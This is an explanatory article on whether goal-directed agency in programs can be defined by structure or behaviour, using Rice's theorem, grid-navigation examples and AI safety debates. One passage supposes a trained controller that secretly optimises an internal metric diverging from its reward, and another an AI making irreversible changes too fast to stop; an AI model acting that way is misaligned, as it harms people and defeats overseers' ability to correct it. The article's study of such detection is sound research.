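# Can goal-directed agency be defined by a program's structure, or only by its behaviour?

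## Programs, the functions they compute, and two ways to define an agent

A goal-directed agent is a system that acts to bring about an outcome, such as a chess program that plays to win or a robot that travels to a charging point. Researchers can define which computer programs are goal-directed agents in two ways. A behavioural definition depends only on how a program responds to what it observes, while a structural definition depends on what is inside the program, such as whether it compares possible plans before it acts. The two can disagree because programs with very different insides can behave identically. Whether any definition avoids this disagreement is partly a question for computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can and cannot compute.

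### Programs, functions and properties

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out. The function it computes pairs each input with the program's output for that input, regardless of how the program produces it. If the program runs forever on some input, the function has no value for that input. Same-function programs are programs that give the same output on every input in a stated domain. *Behavior versus structure*, an explainer from the research group Dovetail, gives x + x and 2x as the simplest example, and two sorting methods as a fuller one. Bubblesort swaps neighbouring items until none is out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts the parts, but both produce the same sorted list. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, if only because a programmer can always add another instruction that doesn't affect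 the output.

Logicians have long distinguished two notions of "function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts functions as sets of input-output pairs with functions as rules for getting from input to output. For example, x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 define the same set of pairs but are arguably different rules.

Properties of programs divide along the same line. A property is extensional if all programs that compute the same function share it or lack it together. "Sorts every list correctly" is extensional: if bubblesort has the property, so does every program with the same outputs. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives the definition in symbols. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program e computes. Then a property P is extensional when

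$$\forall e, f:\ \varphi_e \simeq \varphi_f \Rightarrow (P(e) \Leftrightarrow P(f)).$$

A property P is extensional if, whenever programs e and f compute the same function, P holds of both or of neither. A property is intensional if two programs that compute the same function can differ on it. "Contains a loop" is intensional, since a programmer can write bubblesort with a loop or with a routine that calls itself, and both versions produce the same sorted lists. *Extensional Collapse Situations I* (2011) gives an example of each kind. Whether a program takes more than 100 steps on the input 0 is intensional, while whether it gives any output on 0 is extensional.

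Some intensional properties, such as the presence of a loop, are textual, meaning that a fixed check that always finishes can determine from the code whether a program has them. Others are run-time properties, which concern what happens while the program runs, such as whether a certain routine ever executes.

A property is decidable if some procedure always halts and correctly determines whether a given program has it. Textual properties are decidable by definition. A few run-time properties are also decidable. For example, we can find out whether a program finishes within 100 steps on the input 0 by running it for 100 steps. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, the only decidable extensional properties are the trivial ones, which every program has or every program lacks.

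Whether a property of programs is extensional or intensional depends on what counts as input and output. *Extensional Collapse Situations I* notes that a property can be intensional relative to a simple mathematical model of programs and extensional relative to a richer one. For example, speed becomes part of a program's behaviour if an observer treats running time as part of the output. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) notes that a property can also be extensional for one pair of input and output types but not for another. Two programs can agree on all lists of numbers but not on lists of words, so a claim that they behave the same needs to specify the domain.

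(Readers who know these words from the philosophy of language should be careful. There, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, two functions are intensionally equivalent if they agree in every possible world. By that standard x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 do not differ even intensionally, and the difference between them is "hyperintensional". The usage here is the logicians'.)

The function that matters for a system that acts is its policy, which maps what the system has observed to what it does next, whatever program computes it. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, calls the policy the "agent function" and the text that implements it the "agent program". Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty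 and otherwise moves to the other square. One can write this policy as a table with an action for every possible history of observations, or as a three-line program that uses only the current observation. An experimenter who couldn't see inside the agent could in principle fill in the table by trying every history and recording the response, which is why Russell and Norvig call the table an external characterisation of the agent.

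### The grid navigator

A slightly richer example, the grid navigator, is enough for most of the arguments about agency. The navigator takes as input an n-by-n grid in which some cells are walls, together with its own position and a target, both on open cells. It can move one cell north, east, south or west, and it outputs the first of these directions, in that order, that begins a shortest path to the target. If no path exists, or if it has already arrived, it outputs "stay". The navigator receives the whole grid at each step and needs no memory, so this rule is a complete policy.

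At least three quite different programs compute it.

If the plan lister is already on the target, it outputs "stay". Otherwise it lists all plans of length 1, then all plans of length 2, then length 3, and so on. It orders plans of the same length by their first move, then by their second, and so on, using the fixed order of directions, so north-north comes before north-east. It traces each plan on the grid and discards any that runs into a wall or over the edge. As soon as a plan ends on the target, the program outputs that plan's first move. This is a crude relative of the method Korf (1985) analysed in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, which searches to depth one, discards the results, searches to depth two, and so on. Korf's method always finds a shortest solution because it examines everything at one depth before anything deeper, and the plan lister does so for the same reason. A shortest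 path never enters the same cell twice, so on n² cells it takes at most n² − 1 steps. To guarantee that it halts, the plan lister gives up after that length and outputs "stay".

The distance spreader works without storing a plan. It gives the target the number 0, the target's open neighbours 1, their unnumbered neighbours 2, and so on until it finds no new cells. *Wavefront propagation algorithms* (LaValle, 2020) describes this procedure, which gives each reachable cell its exact distance from the goal and each unreachable cell infinity. The program then steps to a neighbouring cell with a lower number than its own cell's, or outputs "stay" if there is none. If two neighbours tie, a possibility that *Navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) also mentions, the fixed order of directions breaks the tie.

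The third program is a lookup table, which stores the output for each input and retrieves it. A table can be built only for a fixed n. For n = 3, it has 11,520 rows, one for each combination of walls, position and target.

Here is one of those inputs, with P for the navigator's position, T for the target and # for a wall. The numbers on the right are the ones the distance spreader assigns.

```
    input            distances to T

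  .   .   T            2   1   0
  .   #   .            3   #   1
  P   .   .            4   3   2
```

Two shortest paths lead from P to T, one around each side of the wall, and both take four steps. The plan lister goes through 84 plans of lengths 1 to 3 without success, then reaches north-north-east-east as the sixth plan of length 4, and outputs "north". The distance spreader finds a 3 to the north and a 3 to the east, both lower than its own 4, and the tie-break gives "north". The table has "north" in the relevant row. More walls change the answer, and they change it for all three programs alike:

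| Walls | Plan lister | Distance spreader | Lookup table | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Succeeds on the 90th plan | North and east tie at 3 | Retrieves one row | North |
| Centre, and the cell north of P | Succeeds on the 165th plan | Only east has a lower number | Retrieves one row | East |
| Centre, and the cells north and east of P | Fails on all 87,380 plans of up to 8 steps | No number reaches P | Retrieves one row | Stay |

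The plan lister and the distance spreader agree on every grid, not just these. If the navigator has already arrived, or if no path exists, both output "stay". Otherwise, suppose the shortest path from P has length d. The plan lister's first successful plan has length d, and because of the order in which it tries plans, that plan starts in the earliest direction in which a shortest path begins. In the distance spreader, a neighbour has the number d − 1 exactly when some shortest path goes there next, so the earliest such neighbour lies in the same direction. A correctly filled-in table agrees with both by construction, so all three are same-function programs on 3-by-3 grids. Only the plan lister and the distance spreader are same-function programs on grids of every size, because the table has no rows for larger grids.

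Such interchangeability is routine in the theory of robot planning. *Computing navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) treats the map of distances and the map from positions to actions, for a given grid and target, as two representations of one plan, because a programmer can construct either from the other. Someone who only wants the robot to arrive can use whichever requires fewer computing resources.

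### What counts as an agent, and who can check

Definitions of agency differ in how they treat the three navigators. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* describes, and then criticises, one behavioural approach, which says that a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or did something random. (This literature usually calls a system that pushes towards some objective an "optimiser", and the arguments about optimisers and about agents overlap heavily.) This test gives the same result for all three navigators, because they bring the robot to the target equally often and equally fast.

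A structural definition can separate them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar candidates for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They add that this is a property of the system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. The plan lister clearly qualifies, with "ends on the target" as its objective. The lookup table does not, because it retrieves an answer without comparing candidates. The distance spreader is harder to classify because it searches through cells and never holds a candidate plan in memory.

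Russell and Norvig treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, and do not expect it to divide the world sharply into agents and everything else. They remark that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this description would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether some nonempty class of architectures that could reasonably be called agent-like can be specified equally well by function or by syntax. The functional specification would pick out programs by their policies alone, the syntactic one would pick them out by how they are written, and both would have to yield exactly the same programs. Garrabrant noted that Rice's theorem seems to be an obstacle, because if the syntactic specification came with a check that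 always halts, that check would decide an extensional property. Garrabrant guessed that the answer is mostly no, with some hope for a probabilistic version that also takes into account a program's causal history.

The researcher John Wentworth later posed a version of the question and offered a bounty for progress on it, according to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*. Dovetail's own version is the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

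Filan gives a practical reason for wanting a test that works on a program's text, even though it is usually easy to run the program and watch it. Suppose engineers use machine learning to select a controller, a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions, because it earns a high reward in training. Without their knowledge, the controller might itself select actions by how well they score on some internal metric that has so far stayed close to the reward. Filan would be wary of deploying such a controller, since it could bring about unwelcome outcomes once the metric and the reward diverge. If engineers can recognise it only by running it and seeing what it does, they may recognise it too late. Filan therefore wants an objective definition that can be checked from source code. Some behavioural definitions cannot be used this way. For example, if an optimiser is whatever people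 can predict only by assuming that it pursues a goal, then nothing is an optimiser to a person who has the code and can compute the behaviour directly.

Running a program also shows only what it does on the inputs someone tries. A program might match the grid navigator on every 3-by-3 input except one, where it walks away from the target. A tester who tried 10,000 of the 11,520 inputs at random would still have a 13 percent chance of missing the exception. For a system that takes in video or text, no tester could try anywhere near that share of the inputs. *Behavior versus structure* argues for looking inside a system because its structure determines what it will do on all inputs, including those nobody has tried.

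Dovetail thinks either answer to the conjecture would be useful. If agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, observers could bound how agentic a system is without examining its internals, perhaps by using the performance scores that training already produces. If it does not, some systems could perform reliably across a wide range of environments without having an agent's internal structure, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous. A definition of the kind Filan asked for would let engineers tell which kind of system they had built. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had yet found such a definition.

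## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, but it also limits structural definitions of agency. Any structural test that always halts and doesn't give every program the same verdict will give different verdicts to some pair of programs that behave identically. The theorem's proof shows how to construct such a pair.

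### The theorem and its proof

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), Rice studied sets of numbers that a program can list one by one, given unlimited time. Rice thought the paper's most interesting result was perhaps that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". This means that no procedure that always halts can decide, for every such program, whether the set it lists belongs to a given class, unless the class contains all such sets or none.

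Rice's theorem, in its usual modern form, concerns extensional properties, which depend only on the function a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure that always halts can decide it for every program. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, express this in terms of classes of equivalent programs, where two programs belong to the same class exactly when they compute the same function. An extensional property then corresponds to a set of whole classes, and it is decidable only if that set contains every class or none.

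A short proof uses the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The theorem guarantees that a programmer can write a program that reconstructs its own full text and computes with it. The simplest examples are quines, programs that print their own text. A program can use the same technique to pass its text to a subroutine instead.

Hartley Rogers gave an equivalent formulation. Let h be any always-halting transformation that turns program texts into program texts. Then some program p computes the same function as its own transform, h(p). To see why, let d(x), for any program x, be the program that runs x on x's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on the actual input. Writing down d(x) does not require running x, so d always halts. Now let k be a program that outputs h(d(x)) when given x, and let p = d(k). Then

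$$\varphi_p = \varphi_{d(k)} = \varphi_{\varphi_k(k)} = \varphi_{h(d(k))} = \varphi_{h(p)}.$$

A programmer gets a program that refers to itself by choosing a function h that inserts the text x into a larger program as data. The resulting program p behaves like that larger program with p's own text inside it. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) carries out these constructions with strings of C code.

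Rice's theorem follows quickly. Suppose that an always-halting procedure D decides a non-trivial extensional property P. Some program a has P and some program b lacks it. Write a program e that does the following on input x:

1. Reconstruct the text of e.
2. Run D on that text.
3. If D's answer is "has P", run b on x. If D's answer is "lacks P", run a on x.

D always halts, so e always gets to step 3, and D's output is the same for every x. Since P is extensional, e has P exactly when programs that compute the same function have it. If D outputs "has P", then e computes the same function as b, so e lacks P. If D outputs "lacks P", then e computes the same function as a, so e has P. D is wrong in both cases, so no such D can exist.

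*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) identifies three things this argument needs: the ability to run a or b, the ability to decide which to run, and self-reference. The argument therefore may not hold for a programming language that lacks one of them.

*Parametric Church's Thesis* (2021) notes another standard proof strategy, which is to show that a decider for P would solve a problem already known to be undecidable. The usual choice is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose programs that never output anything lack P (if they have it, use the negation of P instead), and that the program *a* has P. For any machine M, we can write a program that first runs M, discards the result, and then runs *a* on its input. This program has P if M halts and lacks P otherwise, so a decider for P could also decide whether M halts.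 *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* accordingly states a stronger version of Rice's theorem, in which every non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard to decide as the halting problem or its complement. The proof by self-reference has a different advantage, which is that it produces a specific program on which any proposed decider D fails.

### Why a decidable criterion separates programs with the same behaviour

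Suppose a structural criterion for agency always finishes, flags some program a as an agent, and does not flag some program b. We can still write the program e with this criterion in place of D, because the construction does not require P to be extensional. We used that assumption only to show that D was wrong.

If the criterion flags e, e computes the same function as b, which the criterion does not flag. If the criterion does not flag e, e computes the same function as a, which the criterion does flag. So e computes the same function as one of the two original programs but gets a different verdict, and we can find out which program by running the criterion on e.

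For example, let a be the plan lister from the previous section, and let b be a program that outputs "stay" on every grid. Let the criterion flag any program whose text contains the plan lister's main loop. The text of e contains the whole plan lister, because e must be able to run it. The criterion therefore flags e, which causes e to output "stay" on every grid. The criterion has flagged a program that does not behave like an agent, which is a false alarm.

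A designer might respond by flagging only programs that begin with the plan lister's main loop. The new criterion has its own e, which it does not flag because e begins by reconstructing its own text. This e then runs the plan lister and navigates perfectly. This is a miss, meaning that the criterion fails to flag a program that behaves like an agent. The designer could add this e to a list of exceptions, but the criterion and the list together form another decidable criterion, and someone can write a new e for that one.

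Rice's theorem answers the strictest version of Garrabrant's question. A syntactic specification with a check that always halts can match a functional one only if it covers all programs or none, and Garrabrant had excluded the empty case.

### Criteria with no misses or no false alarms

A designer could settle for a criterion that avoids one kind of error instead of matching behaviour exactly. For instance, a safety inspector might tolerate false alarms if the criterion never missed an agent. Moyen and Simonsen later proved a stronger theorem that shows the drawback of this compromise. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) restate it in a simplified form in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*.

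Let f and g be two computable functions, and suppose that a decidable criterion flags every program that computes f and no program that computes g. Then we can write a program e that computes g if the criterion flags e, and f otherwise. If the criterion flags e, then e computes g, so by assumption the criterion does not flag it. If the criterion does not flag e, then e computes f, so by assumption the criterion flags it. Both cases are contradictory, so no such criterion exists.

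The proof assumes nothing about programs that compute functions other than f and g. So if a decidable criterion flags every program that computes some particular function, it also flags at least one program for every other computable function. Rice's theorem is the special case in which the criterion gives the same verdict on all programs that compute the same function.

One such criterion is that the program contains a loop or a routine that calls itself. Suppose a programming language has no other way to repeat instructions, and each instruction handles a fixed amount of data. Every program that navigates grids of all sizes then meets the criterion, because without repetition it couldn't take in an arbitrarily large grid. But every other computable function also has a program that meets the criterion, because a programmer can add a pointless loop to any program.

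The designer also cannot remove the false alarms one by one, because a decidable criterion that flags every program for f must flag infinitely many programs for every computable function. Suppose it flagged only finitely many programs for some other computable function g. The designer could list those programs and exempt them. The revised criterion would still be decidable and would still flag every program for f, but it would flag no program for g, which the theorem rules out.

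The same argument works with the verdicts reversed. If there is even one non-agent-like function whose programs a decidable criterion never flags, then every computable function, including every agent-like one, has some program that the criterion doesn't flag.

Baldan and colleagues apply the theorem to program verifiers. A verifier is "sound" if it approves only programs that have the property in question, although it may reject some that have it. Their example is a sound verifier for the property "outputs zero on some input", which must reject every program that always outputs 1. By the theorem, it therefore rejects at least one program for every computable function, including functions that do output zero. So a rejection doesn't rule out any function the program might compute.

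A sound certificate of non-agency would have the same limitation. It would have to reject every program for at least one agent-like policy, so it would also reject some programs that only output "stay". It could still be useful, because the theorem guarantees only that at least one program for each harmless behaviour fails the check. Engineers could therefore rewrite a harmless program until it passed, as programmers already do when a compiler rejects correct code that it cannot verify.

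### Searching in the text and searching in the run

Hubinger and colleagues count a program as an optimiser only if it contains an explicit search. Whether this property is decidable by inspecting the program depends on what "contains" means.

If the criterion is a fixed code pattern, such as the exact text of the plan lister's main loop, it is textual and therefore decidable. But a programmer can write the same loop in infinitely many other ways. If the criterion is the presence of any routine that does what that loop does, it depends on what function a part of the program computes. This is an extensional property of the part, and Rice's theorem applies to routines just as it applies to whole programs.

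Third, the criterion could require that the search run at some point. This is a run-time property, and it seems closer to what people mean when they call a system a searcher. The program e that always outputs "stay" would not meet this criterion, because it contains the whole plan lister but never lists a plan.

Rice's theorem does not cover run-time properties directly, because same-function programs can differ on them. A separate construction shows that this one is undecidable. Let M be any machine that starts with no input. The switching navigator for M does the following on an n-by-n grid:

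1. Simulate M for n steps.
2. If M has halted by then, choose a move with the plan lister.
3. Otherwise, choose a move with the distance spreader.

The plan lister and the distance spreader give the same output on every grid, so the switching navigator computes the same function whether or not M halts. If M halts after exactly five steps, the program spreads distances on grids up to 4-by-4 and lists plans on larger ones. The program lists plans on some grid exactly when M halts, so a procedure that could decide whether a program ever runs a search could solve the halting problem.

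For instance, M could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether this navigator ever lists plans would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture. Knowing the program's behaviour on every grid would not help, because that behaviour is the same whether or not the program lists plans.

If a switching navigator ever lists plans, an observer can confirm this by running the program on larger and larger grids, but no number of runs can establish that a navigator never lists them. For example, a navigator built from a machine that halts only after a trillion steps lists no plans on any grid a tester is likely to try.

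Self-reference gives a more direct proof. Suppose a checker takes any program with a marked routine, always halts, and determines whether that routine ever runs. We can write a navigator that contains the plan lister as its marked routine and runs the checker on its own text. If the checker returns "runs", the navigator uses the distance spreader, and if it returns "never runs", the navigator uses the plan lister. The checker is wrong in both cases, yet the navigator outputs the correct move on every grid.

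Not every run-time property is this hard. A check with a fixed step limit can be decidable, as the table shows.

| Property | Kind | Decidable for all programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the target whenever a path exists | Extensional | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Text contains a fixed plan-listing pattern | Textual | Yes, by reading the text |
| A marked routine starts within 100 steps on a given grid | Run-time | Yes, by running the program for 100 steps |
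| A marked routine starts on some grid | Run-time | No, by the switching navigator |

Every decidable property in the table is intensional, meaning that two programs can compute the same function even though only one of them has the property. The earlier argument therefore applies to all of them.

### Cost and other properties that survive rewriting

Another approach is to measure how much computation a program uses. On an n-by-n grid, the number of plans the plan lister may have to try grows exponentially with the length of the path, while the distance spreader assigns numbers to at most n² cells. Perhaps a definition could use that difference as a sign of search without depending on how the code is written.

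*The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) extends Rice's theorem to properties that can depend on both the function a program computes and the resources it uses, such as time or memory. Asperti defines a "complexity clique" as a set of programs that, if it contains a program, also contains every program that computes the same function with similar resource use. Two programs have similar resource use if it grows at the same rate as inputs get larger, ignoring constant factors. Under very weak assumptions about how resource use is measured, Asperti proved that the only decidable complexity cliques are the trivial ones, which contain either every program or none. If a procedure can confirm membership for every program in a clique, even if it can't always confirm non-membership, then membership depends only on the function computed. For example, no procedure can decide whether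 a program runs in polynomial time, or even confirm this for every program that does.

This is because e runs the checker on its own text, which is the same for every input. The check adds the same number of steps to every run, so it does not affect the rate at which running time grows. So e matches b or a in this rate as well as in function. A decidable criterion for agency must therefore distinguish between some programs that have the same behaviour and the same rate of growth.

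Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, and then in their longer article of 2022, generalised this beyond cost. An "abstract semantics" in their sense assigns to each program a some function π_a, such as its output or its running time, and specifies when two of these functions count as equivalent. They then require two things. One is a mechanical way to combine programs a and b and some data x into a new program, s(a, b, x), which is equivalent to a with the output of b on x as its first input. The other is an interpreter u that can run every program a and remain equivalent to it:

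$$\lambda y.\,\pi_a(\varphi_b(x), y) \equiv_\pi \pi_{s(a,b,x)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_a \equiv_\pi \lambda y.\,\pi_u(a, y).$$

Here λy means "the function that takes y to what follows". They call the first condition the strong smn property and an interpreter that meets the second "fair". Under these conditions, a version of Kleene's theorem holds, and so does the theorem about f and g with "equivalent" in place of "computes the same function". So no decidable set can include every program equivalent to one program and exclude every program equivalent to another.

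In one application, they show that no procedure can decide which programs sort in time proportional to n log n. Merge sort does, while insertion sort takes time proportional to n², though both compute the same function. Their version of Kleene's theorem also implies that every program transformation leaves the growth rate of at least one program's resource use unchanged, even if the transformation may change what programs compute.

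Whether the conditions hold can depend on the type of computer. Baldan and colleagues report that single-tape Turing machines have interpreters that preserve the growth rate of resource use, while multi-tape machines seem not to have such interpreters.

Some properties fall outside the framework. Baldan and colleagues give the example of the number of different variables that a program accesses on a given input. The first condition implies that some program is equivalent to a function with no values, because b might run forever. But the number of variables accessed always has a value, so the condition fails. Exact running times, such as finishing in exactly n² + 2 steps, are also hard to fit in, because an interpreter that adds even one step changes the count. Baldan and colleagues do not prove that fitting them in is impossible.

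The way undecidability proofs work helps explain why textual properties can be decidable. These proofs wrap one program inside another, and they apply to properties that the wrapping preserves. The wrapping preserves the function the program computes, and usually the growth rate, but it always changes the text. A property the proofs don't cover may still be undecidable, so each one needs its own argument.

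### Restricted classes of programs

All these theorems are about procedures that must give the right answer for every program, so people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, the previous section proved that the plan lister and the distance spreader agree on every grid. Rice's theorem rules out only a general method for settling every such question.

Questions that are undecidable in general can also be decidable for a restricted class of programs. Suppose a navigator handles only 3-by-3 grids and must answer within a fixed number of steps. An inspector can run it on all 11,520 inputs, stop each run at the deadline, and see what it outputs and whether it ever lists plans. Without the deadline, a program might run forever on one of the inputs. The deadline also blocks the self-reference argument, because a program would have to simulate its own full-length runs on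 thousands of inputs before the deadline in order to do the opposite of what the inspector's procedure predicts.

Testing a program on every input would take about 5.5 billion runs for 5-by-5 grids and about 3 × 10³³ for 10-by-10 grids. Computer scientists study similar questions for Boolean circuits, which have a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and always produce an output. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* continues the search that Borchert and Stephan began for counterparts of Rice's theorem for circuits. Because we can decide any extensional property of a circuit by trying all its inputs, these counterparts concern how hard a property is to decide.

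Limiting attention to programs that always halt is not enough to make the question decidable. The switching navigator always halts, and it can be written using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, yet whether it ever lists plans is undecidable. Baldan and colleagues suspect that their own method is insufficient for languages limited to such loops, because these languages cannot express an interpreter for all their own programs. The switching navigator example avoids this limitation because it needs no such interpreter.

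Limiting programs to a few simple commands does not make such questions decidable either. Baldan and colleagues study flow charts that can only set a variable to zero, copy a variable, or copy a variable and add one. The only tests check whether a variable equals another variable or a fixed number, and a chart may offer several branches without specifying which to take. They prove that these charts can still simulate any program, so no procedure can find all the dead code in them, meaning the parts that no run reaches. For agency, the same problem arises in telling whether a program ever runs the search code it contains.

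### Wentworth's objection

The programs that defeat a decidable criterion in these proofs are contrived. They contain a copy of the criterion and behave contrary to how it classifies them, and nobody would expect training to produce one by accident. Wentworth makes this kind of objection in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The conjecture is that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states very likely has an internal world model (a part that represents its environment) and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof.

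Wentworth expected people to model agents and environments as arbitrary programs, invoke Rice's theorem, and declare the conjecture false. Wentworth finds this unconvincing because "neither real world agents nor real world environments are arbitrary programs", and because Rice's theorem applies only if the conjecture is formulated in a rather specific way. A proof could use any framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. Wentworth compares the argument from Rice to "proving" that learning is impossible because some very general class of functions takes exponentially many examples to learn. A disproof should still work when the environment has realistic structure, such as a limit on how fast information can travel.

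## Defining goal-directedness by behaviour

A definition of goal-directedness that treats programs with the same policy alike has to depend on behaviour alone. In 2020 Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that we should define it this way. Shimi later conceded that the argument has gaps, but several precise behavioural definitions exist, and we can judge them separately from that argument.

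### Shimi's argument and the replies

Shimi argued that goal-directedness should depend only on what a system does. People in AI safety want to know whether an AI system has to be goal-directed to compete with other systems, and whether making it less goal-directed would make it safer. In Shimi's view, they are therefore using the concept to predict competitiveness and safety, which depend only on the system's behaviour. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems could be equally safe and competitive yet differ in goal-directedness, which would make the concept a poor predictor of either.

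Shimi used "behaviour" to mean everything a system would do in every possible environment, not just what someone has seen it do. Under this definition, two systems that always behave alike are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. Structure still matters in practice because engineers often have only the source code. In Shimi's view, they should use it to compute how goal-directed a system is, but not to define goal-directedness.

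Shimi noticed that the argument needs a further assumption, which is that different levels of goal-directedness lead to different levels of safety or competitiveness. Write B for a system's behaviour, G for its goal-directedness and S for its safety and competitiveness taken together. The second premise is that S = f(B) for some function f. If goal-directedness also determines S, so that S = h(G), and h never gives two levels of G the same value, then

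$$G = h^{-1}(f(B)),$$

and G depends only on B. If h does not exist or is not one-to-one, the conclusion does not follow.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that there is no such h, because goal-directedness was never supposed to determine safety by itself. Ngo compared it to anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us predict whether they will start a fight, but two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, for instance because one is tired and goes to bed. Ngo also thought that a behavioural definition of anger would miss important facts, such as that people can pretend to be angry. Shimi answered that if someone would act the same way in every situation, whether angry or pretending, the difference is irrelevant to predicting a punch. After rereading Ngo's example, however, Shimi agreed that the original argument probably fails. Shimi still wanted to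 call systems with the same behaviour equally goal-directed, but no longer had that argument to support this view.

John Wentworth objected that Shimi had the causal order backwards. If goal-directedness causes behaviour, it can help us predict behaviour without being defined by it. Flu and malaria both cause fever, but two patients with the same temperature chart don't necessarily have the same disease. Wentworth added that an AI system could be dangerous without being goal-directed, by making large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shimi accepted these criticisms but still hoped to specify what matters in behaviour without looking inside the system. Shimi admitted having no conclusive argument that this is possible.

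Ngo also doubted that the disputed cases matter, and could not see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems that behaved the same without doing basically the same thinking. An infinite lookup table would be an exception, but Ngo thought such a remote case should not shape an everyday concept, just as rocket engineers don't need a concept of length that works for parts moving at the speed of light. The three grid navigators show that programs that behave the same but work differently are common for small tasks, so Ngo's point applies only to much more capable systems. If Ngo is right about those systems, a behavioural definition and a structural one could agree on all of them, and the objection would not favour either definition.

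In a follow-up the next year, Shimi defended a weaker position. Shimi wrote that people care about a range of behaviours, such as pursuing subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal, and that researchers need to understand that range better. Shimi denied being a behaviourist and was happy to attribute beliefs and desires to a system based on what it does. Shimi pointed out that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out a structure that makes systems behave in a certain way, so both sides have a reason to describe the behaviour. The main open question for Shimi was whether anyone can formalise that behaviour.

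### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

Shimi's model for a behavioural definition was the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time shown on its dial. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett calls anything that we can predict reliably and in detail this way an intentional system, and holds that being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

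All three grid navigators are very simple intentional systems. Someone who knows that the robot "wants" to reach the target and "knows" where the walls are can predict that it will take a shortest path, without knowing which program it is running.

One objection is that the definition counts everything as goal-directed. In Dennett's example, we could treat a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett replies that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

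The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would gain nothing from the intentional stance, so it seems to follow that humans would have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements and vocal sounds would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who predicted only the particular movements would not know this. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

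Dennett also thinks this behavioural criterion severely limits what can be inside a complex believer. An engineer can connect a thermostat's mechanism to a water tank and make it regulate the water level, because the mechanism has so few links to the world. A system that responds appropriately to many kinds of change has to be much more complex inside, and it could do far fewer other jobs.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

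Dennett offers no way to calculate how well the intentional stance works. One early attempt at a number is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "optimisation power". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a set of possible outcomes and an order of preference over them. If the actual outcome is s, count the outcomes that are at least as good as s, and see what fraction they make up of the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target that the system hit. In bits, the optimisation power is

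$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } s}.$$

If some outcomes are likelier than others without optimisation, the formula uses their probabilities in place of simple counts.

The first grid in the table of navigators has a wall in the centre, the robot in the south-west corner and the target in the north-east corner. If the robot makes exactly four moves, and a blocked move leaves it where it is, it could end in any of the eight open cells. Only one is the target, so counting cells gives a score of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Weighting each outcome by its probability under random moves gives log₂ 128 = 7 bits, because only two of the 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences end on the target (north-north-east-east and east-east-north-north). The score therefore depends on what we think would have happened without optimisation, but not on which of the three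 navigators is running, since they all take the same route.

A program that outputs "north" on every grid also gets a positive score. It ends in the north-west corner, where 28 of the 256 sequences end, so it has 3.2 bits of optimisation power if we suppose that it prefers that corner. Yudkowsky discusses the similar case of a coin that always lands heads. We gain nothing by supposing that the coin wants to land heads, because we can simply say that it always does. Yudkowsky therefore recommends the intentional stance only if describing a system's preferences and power shortens our total description of what happens, and no better description leaves them out. Unlike Dennett, Yudkowsky accepts that whether to use the stance depends on the observer, so a sufficiently powerful mind might not need it for humans.

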